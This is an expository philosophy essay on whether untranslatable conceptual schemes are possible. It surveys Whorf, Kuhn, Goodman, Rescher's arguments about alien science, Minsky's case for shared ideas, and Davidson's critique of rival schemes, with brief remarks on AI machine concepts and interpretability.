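# Untranslatable conceptual schemes and whether any intelligence must be interpretable

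## What would it mean for a mind to have concepts we cannot translate?

An untranslatable conceptual scheme would be a way of thinking about the world that no human language could express. Philosophers of language, mind and science have disputed for more than half a century whether one could exist. The candidates include distant human cultures, abandoned scientific theories, animals and extraterrestrials. AI systems are now candidates too, because a system trained on data can learn distinctions that no programmer wrote into it. Some philosophers think a mind could be so unlike ours that we would never understand it. Others think that calling something a mind already assumes that someone could understand it.

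### The basic terms

A concept is a component of thought that a thinker can reuse in other thoughts. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, gives the example of thinking that birds fly, which combines a concept of birds with a concept of flying. The thought that penguins do not fly uses the same concept of flying. People use concepts to sort things and to draw conclusions about them. For example, someone who classes an animal as a bird will expect it to lay eggs. There is still debate about what kind of thing a concept is, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but the role of concepts in sorting and inference is fairly uncontroversial.

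A conceptual scheme is a system of concepts that a thinker or community uses to classify and describe things. Colour words are a small example. Greek has one word for light blue and another for dark blue, but none that covers both as the English "blue" does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Whorfianism*. A whole scheme would also include concepts of objects, causes, persons and numbers.

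Translation matches sentences of one language with sentences of another that mean the same, as when a Spanish phrasebook pairs "La nieve es blanca" with "Snow is white". Interpretation is the wider task of working out what a speaker means and believes, whether or not an exact translation exists. People do it within a single language all the time. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines a ketch sailing past while a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands.) Perhaps the friend has misjudged the boat. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" differently from you. You have to work out what he means and what he believes together, since each depends on the other. Philosophers call this task radical interpretation when the interpreter starts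 with no knowledge of the speaker's language or beliefs.

### Where the idea of rival schemes came from

Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, traces the idea of a conceptual scheme to Immanuel Kant, who held that the world supplies raw data through the senses and the mind supplies the categories and the forms of space and time that turn the data into knowledge. Kant thought that all human beings share a single scheme and that Euclid's geometry is a fixed part of it. In the twentieth century, Rudolf Carnap allowed for several schemes. Euclid's axioms belong to the framework of classical mechanics, Riemann's to the framework of general relativity, and neither set is compulsory. Once there can be more than one scheme, it makes sense to ask whether people who use different ones can understand each other.

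The philosopher W. V. O. Quine rejected Carnap's sharp line between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that depend on observation, but he kept the broader contrast between scheme and experience. For Quine, the conceptual scheme of science is a tool for predicting future experience from past experience, and it is tested against experience as a whole, not one sentence at a time. In a passage that Davidson quotes, Quine also observes that translators have to adapt another person's scheme to their own in the act of translating it. A smooth translation may therefore reflect the translator's habits as well as the speaker's.

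The most famous example of a supposedly alien conceptual scheme is the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's account of Hopi, a Native American language of Arizona. Whorf held that people form the same picture of the universe from the same physical evidence only if their languages are similar or can somehow be "calibrated". In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, published after his death, Whorf (1950) wrote that Hopi has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to time. Instead of past, present and future, he said, Hopi speakers divide reality into the manifested and the manifesting. The manifested is everything that is or has been open to the senses, with no division between past and present. The manifesting includes the future and everything mental, such as desire and purpose. For example, the verb *tunatya* is usually translated "hope", but according to Whorf it also carries something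 of thought, desire and cause. He said that when it takes the ending that marks the start of an action, it means "comes true" rather than "begins to hope".

Whorf's facts are in doubt. In 1983 the linguist Ekkehart Malotki published a long study with hundreds of examples of Hopi words and forms for temporal relations, and specialists still argue over how much of Whorf's claim it overturns. Whorf's method is a separate problem, because he admitted that only Hopi could properly describe Hopi metaphysics and that his English was an approximation, yet his paper gives readers a fair idea of the difference he had in mind.

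Linguists now distinguish a strong form of Whorf's view, that language determines thought, from a weak form, that language only influences it. The evidence on Greek colour words supports the weak form. In experiments, native Greek speakers categorised light and dark blue chips faster than others did. But English speakers can also see the distinction, and Greek speakers can understand the idea of a single hue between green and violet.

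Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend found their examples in the history of science. In 1962 both began to call certain pairs of theories incommensurable, a word they took from geometry. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. As Kuhn (1983) later put it in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, they claimed that words such as "force", "mass" and "element" often change their meaning when the theory changes, and that it is then impossible to define all the terms of one theory in the vocabulary of the other.

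Thomas Kuhn's account of the word "planet" illustrates how a concept could resist translation. Followers of Ptolemy, who put the earth at the centre of the heavens, counted the sun as a planet but not the earth. Followers of Copernicus did the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn thought that the Copernican sentence "Planets orbit the sun" is incoherent in Ptolemaic vocabulary, not just false. On his view, a Ptolemaic astronomer could not simply add the Copernican concept to the existing vocabulary, because the kinds in a scientific vocabulary may not overlap unless one includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". The two groupings of planets overlap, but neither includes the other.

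Kuhn came to this problem as a graduate student baffled by Aristotle's physics. The passages made sense once he saw that Aristotle's word for motion covers growth, decay and other kinds of change, with movement from place to place as one special case. He later described the historian's task as learning a language. The historian becomes bilingual and keeps the two vocabularies apart instead of translating between them, so a person can interpret a text without being able to translate it.

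Incommensurable theories can still be compared, as Kuhn repeatedly insisted. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* gives a reason: theories can share a subject matter without sharing the meanings that translation requires. For example, a Ptolemaic and a Copernican astronomer can both point at Mars, predict where it will be next month, and then check their predictions against its observed position.

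### Four claims that sound alike

A person who calls a concept untranslatable may mean that our language has no word for it yet, or that it can't be expressed briefly, though people can learn it. A stronger claim is that humans could never learn it, and the strongest is that nobody could recognise it as thought. Evidence for the first two claims gives very little support to the other two.

Relativity theory introduced a concept that no language had a phrase for. Before Einstein, physicists called two events simultaneous without specifying a frame of reference. Suppose lightning strikes a railway embankment in two places, and a woman standing midway between them sees both flashes at once. She concludes that the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger on a passing train is level with her when, by her reckoning, the lightning strikes. He is moving towards one flash and away from the other, so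 he sees the forward flash first. He too is midway between the two places on the train where the lightning hit, and light travels at the same speed for both observers, so he has to conclude that the forward strike came first. Both are right, because events are simultaneous only *relative to* a frame of reference, such as the embankment or the train. Einstein explained this concept in ordinary German, and other people learned it. Davidson counts it among the impressive but familiar conceptual changes that a single language can describe.

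The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a concept with no short expression in ordinary English, and he called it "grue". Following the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, choose a future time *t*, say the start of 2030:

*A thing is grue if and only if either someone examines it before t and it is green, or nobody examines it before t and it is blue.*

An emerald that a gemmologist inspects in 2027 and finds to be green is grue. An emerald that nobody examines until 2031 is grue only if it is blue. No stone has to change colour. Suppose that every emerald in the gemmologist's notebook is green. Each is also grue, so the notebook fits "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ on the emerald of 2031, which would be green under the first and blue under the second.

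Goodman asked why the evidence should favour green over grue. We can't rule out "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since "green" would also need a date if we had started with different words. Suppose people grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which applies to things examined before *t* if they are blue and to all other things if they are green. They would have to define "green" this way: a thing is green if someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, and Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because we have a long record of making predictions with it. For translation, the symmetry means that whether a concept has a short expression depends on which words a speaker starts with. Philosophers call a predicate grue-like when its grouping looks gerrymandered to us in this way,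 but an English speaker can learn to apply one in a few minutes.

Kuhn's reading of Aristotle is about the most extreme case of this kind. Kuhn thought that some of Aristotle's statements cannot be expressed in Newtonian vocabulary, even if that vocabulary is enriched and the translation can be any length, but he still learned to understand them. Whorf likewise wrote about a scheme that he believed he had learned. Even if we accept both men's accounts, neither describes anything close to a concept that humans cannot grasp.

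We can imagine a deep-sea species whose members sort ocean currents into two kinds. Which kind a current belongs to depends on ten thousand measurements at once, no simpler rule gives the same answers, and a human lifetime of practice would not be enough to learn to tell them apart. The animals steer by the distinction, signal it to each other, and use it to find food, so we would have good evidence that they draw it. We could even build a device that takes the measurements and lights a lamp whenever a current is of the first kind. A sailor with the lamp would know which currents belong together but not what they have in common. This story seems to involve no contradiction. One could object that people already use concepts they only partly understand, relying on instruments and experts for the rest, and that the lamp and a name would give the sailor the concept in the same way. Whether the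 sailor has the concept therefore depends on how much understanding that requires.

The remaining claim needs a stranger example. Suppose that slow changes of temperature in a cloud of interstellar gas are in fact an argument between two thinkers. A single sentence takes ten million years, and nothing in the pattern corresponds to any object or event that an observer could pick out. Every possible observer, human or not, would see only noise. The sea creatures' successful behaviour was a sign of thought, but here we stipulate that there is thought and rule out anything that could be a sign of it. Someone who believes that there can be facts for which no evidence is possible will accept the story as a remote possibility, while someone who doesn't will suspect that "argument" and "thinkers" no longer mean anything in it.

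### Detecting, predicting, interpreting, translating

We can also detect a mind, and partly predict what it will do, without being able to translate it. Suppose you hear a neighbour through the wall, talking on the telephone in a language you do not know. You have detected a mind. After a few weeks you can predict that she will call on Sundays at six and that a particular word will usually come just before she laughs. If you work out that she is worried about her brother's operation and is making light of it, you have interpreted her. Translating her requires giving English sentences that mean the same as hers.

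Detecting a distinction, predicting behavior, translating and understanding are separate achievements, and one can occur without another. Tide tables predict the sea very accurately, although the sea has no mind to interpret. A tourist with a phrasebook can translate a stranger's remark correctly and miss that it was a joke. Kuhn's historian understands Aristotle without being able to translate everything he wrote. The sailor with the lamp has detected a distinction and may use it to predict where the animals will go, without being able to say what the distinction is.

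Philosophers of language and AI researchers use the word "interpretable" differently, which causes confusion. For a philosopher of language, a speaker is interpretable if someone could work out what the speaker means and believes from the speaker's words, actions and circumstances. For an AI researcher, a system is interpretable to the extent that people can understand how its internal workings produce its outputs. Interpretability research, in this sense, is the study of what the internal states of AI systems represent and do. Something can be interpretable in one sense without being interpretable in the other. You can work out what a friend means without knowing anything about neurons, and an engineer can explain how a thermostat works even though it has no meanings or beliefs. Both senses matter for what might be called a machine concept, a distinction that an AI system draws and uses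 whether or not people have a word for it. A researcher might locate such a distinction inside the system and still not know how to put it into words.

Most of the classic positions come from three philosophers. Readers usually take Nicholas Rescher to say that extraterrestrials with other needs, senses and surroundings could have a science so different from ours that we could not match its concepts and questions to our own. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), Donald Davidson concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that other people's concepts or beliefs differ radically from their own, and that talk of rival schemes therefore makes no good sense. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. He is usually taken to mean that understanding a speaker depends on sharing a form of life,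 the common activities and reactions in which people use their words.

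## Why did Rescher think alien science could be radically unlike ours?

Nicholas Rescher first argued that alien science could be radically unlike ours in *Extraterrestrial Science* (1984), a journal article reprinted the next year in a collection of essays on alien intelligence. He repeated the argument in *Epistemology* (2003), along with estimates of how rare a science like ours might be.

### What would make it science?

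Rescher defines science by its aims. A community has a science if it sets out to explain, predict and control nature, so alien theories could count as science even if they were nothing like ours. He rejects a definition by content because our own past science would fail it. The Greek thinkers before Socrates started the enterprise, but hardly any of their doctrines survive in modern science, and today's physics is also very different from Newton's. A species on the ocean floor might keep records of small tremors, use them to forecast when a volcanic vent will erupt, move its young in time, and argue about what went wrong when a forecast fails. On Rescher's definition, it would have a science of vents even if none of its terms matched "magma" or "temperature".

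The definition also limits how strange an alien science can be. We could not say that these creatures argue about a failed forecast unless we could recognise their arguments as arguments, and that takes some interpretation. Rescher accepts this. He asks whether we would call their activities science "once we came to understand them", so he assumes that we could find out what the activities are for. He similarly argued against Davidson that we can recognise a language without being able to translate it. His aliens are unlike the two thinkers in the gas cloud, whose argument looks like noise to every observer.

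Rescher's main argument starts from the idea that science is an interaction between nature and whoever investigates it. Nature is the same for everyone, but investigators bring their own senses, instruments, practical needs and ideas about what is worth knowing. In Rescher's example, a botanist, a chemist, a painter and a woodcarver examine the same piece of driftwood and produce descriptions that barely overlap. He concludes that the result depends so heavily on both nature and the investigator that we cannot separate their contributions. The example does not really support a conclusion that strong. The botanist's finding that the wood is oak and the chemist's finding that it is full of salt are both true, and either of them could explain her finding to the other.

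### Different mathematics, topics and concepts

Rescher suggests that aliens might have an arithmetic without numbers. They could say that one thing is larger than another, but not how many times larger. Geologists already do something like this when they rank the hardness of minerals by which will scratch which. Topaz ranks above quartz, but the ranking doesn't show how much harder it is. Rescher also imagines beings who have topology, the study of features that survive stretching and bending (such as whether a loop is closed), but not analysis, the branch of mathematics that includes calculus. *A philosophy of first contact* (Simons 2021) quotes the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who gave ideas of this kind to imaginary sea creatures. They never break a quantity into countable pieces and they know nothing about fire, but the laws of fluid flow are as obvious to them as gravity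 is to us.

Mathematicians can make part of this suggestion precise. The mathematical psychologist Louis Narens (1997) divides elementary arithmetic into two parts: the ability to add, multiply and compare particular whole numbers, and the concept of the whole numbers as a set. He thinks technology needs the first part but may not need the second, and he points out that some systems have only the first. The real numbers, which mark every point on a continuous line, are one such system. Suppose some beings can talk about points on the line, add and multiply them, and say which of two is greater. They can define one, then one plus one, and so on, and work out that two and two make four. But the logician Alfred Tarski's work implies that no formula in their vocabulary picks out all the whole numbers and nothing else. Any such formula picks out a finite number of separate points and unbroken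 stretches of the line, whereas the whole numbers are infinitely many separate points.

These beings could not define a prime number either. On the continuous line, you can divide any number by any other except zero, so division does not distinguish seven from eight. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, astronomers recognise an alien message because it consists of prime numbers. Narens's beings could check each number in the same message and still have no way of saying what the numbers have in common. But describing such beings in a formal system does not show that real creatures could think that way. A creature that keeps track of its young, or repeats a procedure until it works, has a use for whole numbers, and it is hard to imagine a technological species that does neither.

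Alien science could differ from ours even more easily in its choice of topics. Rescher expects that porpoises with a science would excel at hydrodynamics but know no crystallography, and he doubts that mole-like creatures would ever think of optics. Beings on a planet without lightning or lodestones might never study electromagnetism. Our own astronomy depends on the fact that we live on the surface of a planet, have eyes, and once used the positions of the stars to decide when to plant crops.

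But where a science starts need not limit what it can later discover. Humans cannot see radio waves or X-rays, yet we have detailed theories of both because we built instruments that detect them. A mole physicist who noticed that shallow tunnels are warmer by day could eventually infer the existence of sunlight. Rescher therefore needs a reason to think that the early differences would last. His reason is that each answer affects which questions make sense next, so two species that start far apart could keep moving apart, even though they would get the same answer if they asked the same question. But separate lines of inquiry sometimes converge. Electricity, magnetism and light began as three subjects with their own experiments and vocabularies, until physicists in the nineteenth century discovered that one theory covers all three.

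Differences in concepts matter most for translation. Galen, whose ideas dominated European medicine for more than a thousand years, explained disease by an imbalance among four bodily fluids called humours. Louis Pasteur explained it by microbes. Rescher thinks these are hardly rival accounts of the same things, because neither theory has a place for what the other describes. An alien science could likewise leave out most of what ours describes. Rescher imagines intelligent beings that are loose collections of units, where one unit can belong to several beings at once. Social concepts might become so important to them that they described all of nature in social terms. We would find this very hard to follow, since we have no experience of sharing parts with one another.

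Rescher compares the science of distant aliens with human science in the distant future. We can't predict what future scientists will believe, or even what they will ask, because their questions will grow out of answers nobody has yet. A chemist in 1800 could not have asked how electrons hold molecules together, since no one discovered the electron until 1897. Rescher thinks alien science would be out of our reach in much the same way. He says the aliens might just barely be able to teach it to us, but they almost certainly couldn't explain it. Explaining something means putting it in terms of concepts the listener already has, while a teacher can also give a pupil new concepts through years of examples, exercises and corrections. Kuhn relied on a similar distinction when he said that historians can learn an old scientific vocabulary they cannot translate.

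The comparison with the future suggests that alien science would be hard to learn, but not impossible. Benford observes that Aristotle could have had no opinion about quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, because he had no concept of a quantum or a light wave. Physics students now learn the theory after several years of preparation, and there is no reason to think Aristotle would have done worse with the same schooling. Alien science would be harder in one respect, because alien teachers would not know which examples we find easy. The physicists who built quantum electrodynamics had human senses and habits of thought, so their textbooks begin with examples that suit a human reader.

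### How rare would science like ours be?

Rescher puts numbers on his view by starting with all the stars in the observable universe and estimating what fraction get through each of a series of stages:

| Stage | Fraction that reach it | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the observable universe | | 10²² |
| Habitable planets | 1 in 100 | 10²⁰ |
| Planets with intelligent life | 1 in 1 million | 10¹⁴ |
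| Civilizations with some kind of science | 1 in 10 million | 10⁷ |
| Civilizations with a science like ours | 1 in 10 million | about 1 |

Each row combines several guesses. To get from intelligence to science, for example, a species needs hands or something like them, large organised societies, institutions that preserve knowledge, a technology that keeps changing, and an interest in theory. For the last row, Rescher guesses that only one scientific civilization in a thousand uses its science to guide its technology, and only one in ten thousand of those studies natural processes close enough to the ones we study. On these estimates, we may be the only civilization in the observable universe with our sort of science. Rescher concludes that we should not expect aliens to be scientifically "ahead" of us, because one traveller can be ahead of another only if both are on the same road.

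Rescher warns that the figures deserve little credence, but he thinks their general tendency is informative. That seems too generous, because the result is the product of twelve guessed fractions. If each were three times larger, the final number would be about 530,000 instead of one. Swartz (2001) complains in *Beyond Experience* that calculations of this kind rest on so many shaky assumptions that it is unreasonable to believe the results. The astronomy has held up fairly well. Rescher's figures imply about a billion habitable planets in each galaxy, and Johnston (2025) writes in *If you met an alien, what would you say to it?* that there may be billions in the Milky Way. But the guess of one in ten thousand in the last row of the table is just Rescher's opinion that alien interests would rarely resemble ours, so the calculation cannot be evidence for that opinion.

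Some of the other guesses depend on a view of human history that is open to question. Rescher says that only the Mediterranean and European civilization developed natural science in a form that everyone now recognises. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson and the cartoonist Andy Warner say instead that modern science combined traditions from many places, including the optics of Ibn al-Haytham and the careful records of Chinese officials. They also mention the school that Madhava founded in Kerala, in southern India, where mathematicians worked out infinite series and parts of calculus centuries before Newton and Leibniz. If people in Kerala and Europe reached some of the same mathematics separately, it may be less peculiar to one history than Rescher suggests. But both groups were human, and Rescher's argument is about aliens.

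### One world, one science

Many scientists have drawn the opposite conclusion from the fact that we share a universe with any aliens there may be. Rescher calls their reasoning the "one world, one science" argument. Its best-known defender was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote that "Science is the Greek of the interstellar Rosetta Stone". (The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts. Scholars could read the Greek, and used it to decipher the hieroglyphs.) The argument goes roughly like this:

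1. There is one universe, and the same laws of nature hold everywhere in it.
2. Any civilization that can send signals between the stars has studied those laws with some success.
3. Those who successfully study the same laws arrive at the same mathematics and physics.
4. Therefore any civilization we can contact shares mathematics and physics with us, and we can use them to start a conversation.

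The evidence for the first premise is good. Nineteenth-century scientists worked out the second law of thermodynamics with primitive engines and flasks of gas, and according to Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, physicists have recently confirmed that it also holds when black holes merge more than a billion light years away. Rescher does not dispute this premise either, but he criticizes the third. He says people have thought of the sun as a god, a mass of fire and a thermonuclear reactor, so thinking about the same object does not guarantee having the same ideas about it. The example shows that people can hold different views of the sun, but not that they could keep all of these views after studying it further. A fire as big as the sun would burn out within thousands of years, so anyone from any planet who learned the sun's real age would have to give up the idea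 that it is a mass of fire.

Rescher has a better reply to the related argument that all intelligent beings face the same problem of coping with the same world, and so are likely to solve it in the same way. He denies that the problem is the same. A creature floating in the clouds of a gas giant lives under the same laws as we do, but it does not need to know how to build a bridge or store grain. In *Alien Mathematics*, Devito (2010) claims, more modestly than Sagan, that we are most likely to share the mathematics that applies to physics and astronomy. Even this would require aliens to be interested in the same parts of physics and astronomy as we are.

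The philosopher André Kukla (2008), in *The One World, One Science Argument*, holds that the argument fails even if we grant its disputed assumptions. Even if there is exactly one correct science, every civilization's theories are part of it, and nobody's concepts are strange to anyone else, we could still be unable to find anything to talk about with aliens, because they might know different parts of that science than we do. Kukla calls this the selection problem. For example, we might know a great deal of chemistry while the aliens know a great deal about turbulence, and we would not have a common subject just because all of it is true in one universe.

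Kukla considers whether the fundamental laws of physics, mathematics, radio, or the conditions that both species live under could be a topic that both sides would be sure to know. He concludes that the problem is intractable. Some of these candidates have clear weaknesses. Humans built steam engines, telegraphs and aeroplanes before anyone had a quantum theory of matter, so a species could be quite advanced without knowing the fundamental laws. Mathematics contains infinitely many theorems, so the problem of choosing a topic recurs. Radio looks more promising, since anyone who sends us a radio signal must be able to make a transmitter, but they might make one without a theory like ours. Kukla also regards the premise of a single science as unnecessary, presumably because two species with a reliable common topic could start talking about it whether or not the rest of their sciences agreed.

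The selection problem is most serious for people who exchange messages across light years without ever meeting. If the aliens land, both sides can look at the same falling rock. Johnston asks whether physics might still work as a Rosetta Stone in that case. We could get the visitors to explain how an object falls and compare their explanation with ours. The two explanations might not match, but both sides would have a shared subject to discuss.

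### Minsky's case for common ideas

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave a different reason for optimism in the same collection as Rescher's article. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) argues that any aliens we meet will think in ways like ours because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. Minsky admits that his arguments are very weak, but they are interesting because they do not assume that aliens share our senses, needs or planet.

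Minsky argues that an animal that didn't divide the world into objects could not learn from experience. The features of a scene with fifty features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and an animal that treated each combination as new would never see the same thing twice. It does better if it groups features that go together, as we do when we see a dog instead of a patch of brown and a bark. Minsky thinks that similar pressures lead to ideas of causes and goals. An animal that can tell which of its actions leads to which result can make plans, and one with a goal can break a hard problem into easier ones. He thinks these ideas are easy to evolve and have no easily evolved alternatives.

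Minsky also argues that some simple ideas have no near neighbours, which he calls the sparseness principle. It came partly from an experiment with Turing machines, which are imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a list of rules. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow began to list all the possible machines, starting with those that have the fewest rules, and looked at what the first few thousand did. Some stopped at once, many erased whatever was on the tape, and most repeated the same steps for ever. The few that did anything interesting all made a string of symbols longer, one symbol at a time, endlessly, which is a simple kind of counting. Minsky concludes that any mind that searches through simple procedures will soon come across the same arithmetic as ours.

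Trying to change arithmetic slightly illustrates the principle. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. Their difference is 6, so 6 must equal 0, and then 4 plus 5 makes 3. Mathematicians have uses for a system like this, but it is a poor way to count sheep, because nine sheep would be the same number as three. If we instead leave out the number 4, we have to adjust all the other numbers to compensate, and we end up only renaming them. Minsky thinks this rigidity explains why people who disagree about almost everything else can communicate perfectly about numbers.

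Minsky and Rescher agree more than they first appear to. Rescher says it is hard to see how beings could have anything worth calling science if they lacked concepts of space, time, process, unit, function and order. Those concepts are a good part of what Minsky expects aliens to share with us, and "unit" is somewhat hard to reconcile with an arithmetic without numbers. The two men differ over how much more the aliens would have in common with us. Even if every intelligent species can count and thinks in terms of objects and causes, it does not follow that they all have concepts of bacteria, electric charge or inflation. Minsky concedes that sparseness has to fail at some point, since complicated things can vary in many ways, and that communication may be impossible with beings who evolved so far beyond us that we can't sympathise with what matters to them.

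The Turing machine experiment is weakened by the fact that which procedures count as simple depends on how we describe them, just as Goodman's "grue" shows that whether a concept has a short definition depends on the vocabulary we start with. Minsky ranked procedures by the number of rules a Turing machine needs, and a Turing machine works on a row of separate symbols, which makes counting rather natural. The choice of language matters little for long programs, because a translator of fixed length can convert one language into another. But the translator may be longer than a very short program, and Minsky's machines were very short. A species that evolved to steer through swirling currents might find some problems about flow simpler than counting. We would need to compare learners with different starting points to find out how strongly a shared world leads them to the same ideas. Researchers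 now try to do this by looking for common concepts in separately trained AI systems.

Similar organs have sometimes evolved separately, as with the strikingly similar eyes of octopuses and mammals. Swartz objects that such cases are fairly rare, and that arguing from similar organs to similar theories relies on an analogy. He is also unimpressed by examples of independent discovery. Leibniz and Newton both invented calculus, but Leibniz did not invent Newton's mechanics, and more than two thousand years passed between Euclid's geometry and the first alternatives to it. Swartz's examples count against the idea that our particular theories were inevitable, but they are less of a problem for Minsky, who claims only that certain very simple ideas are hard to avoid.

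### From Lem's novels to Whiteson's physics

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined what might happen if no such common ground existed. In *His Master's Voice*, scientists receive what may be a message from the stars and never find out what it means, or even whether it is a message. In *Solaris*, they spend generations studying an ocean that covers a planet and seems to be alive. It responds to their instruments, but never in the same way twice. Simons thinks Lem was attacking what Lem called "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that humans are ready to understand anything the universe may send them. Lem chose to make contact fail, so the novels are not evidence of how likely failure is. But they describe well how scientists could fail before reaching even a wrong answer, because they do not know what to ask.

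Simons rejects Lem's fatalism, and one of his examples comes from the history of electromagnetism. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current can move a compass needle. The historian Friedrich Steinle has argued that researchers at first had no concepts in which to state such results in general terms, let alone explain them. Michael Faraday and André-Marie Ampère did much of their work by varying the experiments to see what mattered before they had a theory to test, and they eventually found suitable concepts. Unlike a mind, an electric current cannot mislead an investigator or lose interest, but the case shows that people who lack the right questions can sometimes work their way towards them.

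Whiteson has revived Rescher's doubt in the last two years, most fully in *Do Aliens Speak Physics?*, his 2025 book with Warner. In his view, Sagan and many other physicists are wrong to infer, from the claim that the laws of physics hold everywhere, that everyone must discover them. He quotes the string theorist Thomas van Riet, who has no doubt that aliens will discover string theory. Whiteson and Warner also question whether advanced technology requires science. Swordsmiths refined their methods for generations without knowing anything about the structure of metals, and people brewed beer long before anyone saw a yeast cell. Both writers admit that understanding speeds up invention, and they don't know whether trial and error could get anyone to the stars. If it could, aliens who reached us might control nature very well and have no explanations to give us. By Rescher's definition such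 beings would hardly have a science, because explanation is one of science's aims.

Whiteson and Warner, like Rescher, break the question into a chain of probabilities. They extend the equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised in 1961 to estimate the number of civilizations we might hear from. According to Johnston, the four terms they add are the chances that a civilization has developed science, that we could communicate with it, that its questions would make sense to us, and that we would gain from its answers. This has an advantage over Rescher's list because it separates communicating with aliens from sharing their interests, and we might understand some aliens' questions without caring about them.

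Whiteson's most useful addition to the debate is about why nature is understandable. We can describe the temperature and pressure of the air in a room without following each molecule, and we can predict a planet's orbit without knowing what the planet is made of. Physicists call such large-scale patterns emergent. As Whiteson told the journalist Gayoung Lee, in *Aliens Might Not Do Physics Like We Do*, nobody knows whether the simplicity of these patterns belongs to the universe or comes from the way we filter it. If it belongs to the universe, aliens will probably study planets and particles as we do, but if it comes from us, they may pick out quite different patterns from the same events. *Do aliens do physics?* (Whiteson, 2026) suggests that aliens might even understand time and causality differently. Minsky would have answered that any creature that acts needs to know which actions lead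 to which results, and in what order, so it needs at least a rough idea of cause and of before and after. But a theory of time contains much more than before and after, as Einstein's account of simultaneity shows.

### Different, difficult or impossible?

Rescher gives us good reason to think that alien science could be very different from ours. His argument needs only a few plausible assumptions: that science takes effort, that inquirers put their effort into what interests them, and that other species would have different interests. His claim that science like ours is extremely rare is less convincing, because his numbers depend on the diversity he wants to establish.

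Rescher also makes it plausible that an alien science would be very hard for us to learn. Its concepts might come from a way of life we had never lived, and we would have to learn them in an order that suited the aliens. The difficulty would depend partly on how much the aliens shared with us at the start. Minsky's concepts of objects, causes and numbers would help a lot, because they would let both sides agree on simple facts and correct simple mistakes, which is how most teaching begins.

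Rescher's argument does not show that any alien science would be impossible for us to learn. To show that, he would need to discuss the limits of human learning, and his reasons are nearly all about senses, needs, interests and history. The deep-sea animals that sort currents by ten thousand measurements at once are a better example of a concept we might be unable to learn, because a human brain may lack the capacity for it. Rescher sometimes sounds doubtful that we could understand an alien science at all, but his remark about teaching leaves the possibility open. Suppose that a woman spends thirty years at an alien school, learns to use the theories she finds there, and comes home unable to put them into English. She would understand something that her teachers could teach her but that, as Rescher predicted, nobody could explain to her.

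## Does the idea of a wholly untranslatable language make sense?

In an address to the American Philosophical Association on 28 December 1973, Donald Davidson argued that we cannot make sense of a language that is wholly untranslatable into ours. If he was right, we could have no reason to say that Rescher's most distant aliens speak at all unless we could translate much of what they say. Davidson dealt first with total failure of translation, where we could translate no significant range of the sentences in a language. For partial failure, he relied on the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter must count a speaker right in most matters.

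### Schemes as languages

Davidson finds a paradox in the common comparison of conceptual schemes to points of view. We can say that two photographs show a mountain from different points of view because we can mark both cameras on one map. To compare two schemes in the same way, we would need one description that covered both, and if we had one, the schemes would not be so very different. Whorf and Kuhn explained supposedly incommensurable ways of thinking in ordinary English. Hilary Putnam thought it "totally incoherent" to tell us that Galileo had incommensurable notions and then describe them at length.

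*In defence of untranslatability* (Sankey, 1990) replies that the complaint applies only to people who express an idea in the language that supposedly cannot express it. Kuhn claimed only that the vocabulary of one theory cannot express the vocabulary of another, and English contains both. Feyerabend, for example, used everyday English to explain what "impetus" meant in medieval physics, and then argued that it cannot be defined using Newton's principles. This reply clears Kuhn and Feyerabend of contradicting themselves, but it does not help anyone who believes in a language that cannot be translated into English at all.

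To discuss a wholly untranslatable language, Davidson needs a way to tell conceptual schemes apart, so he distinguishes them by language. If we can translate Danish into Thai, Danes and Thais can share a scheme. A scheme therefore corresponds to a set of languages that translate into one another, and a rival scheme would need a language outside that set. Davidson considers separating schemes from languages, but then a mind with one set of categories would be using a language with another, and we would have to ask which set took priority. He also denies that anyone could temporarily set language aside to compare schemes from a neutral position, because a person who lost all language would also lose the ability to think.

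The link between schemes and languages is open to question. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he moves from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative schemes. Goodman's "grue" suggests how the first claim could be true and the second false. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could translate everything we say, and we could do the same for them. But they would class a green emerald of 2027 with a blue one of 2031, and they would expect emeralds that nobody has examined by 2030 to be blue. If a scheme is a system of concepts for classifying things, theirs seems to differ from ours. Davidson's argument against untranslatable languages could then succeed without ruling out strange ways of thinking that we can translate.

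### Why not make it true by definition?

Davidson thinks that nothing counts as a language unless we can translate it. He is tempted to stipulate this, observing that any evidence that we could not interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech. But because the claim is not self-evident, he thinks it should follow from an argument.

Davidson looks for an argument in the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to represent himself as believing it. It is hard to see how we could credit a speaker with such an exact belief unless we could translate his words. Davidson admits that this is not yet an argument against untranslatable languages. The point also applies better to exact beliefs than to rough ones. A farmer who sees strangers shouting and waving at her from across a river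 can tell that they want her to get her cows off the bridge, even if she never learns what any of their words mean.

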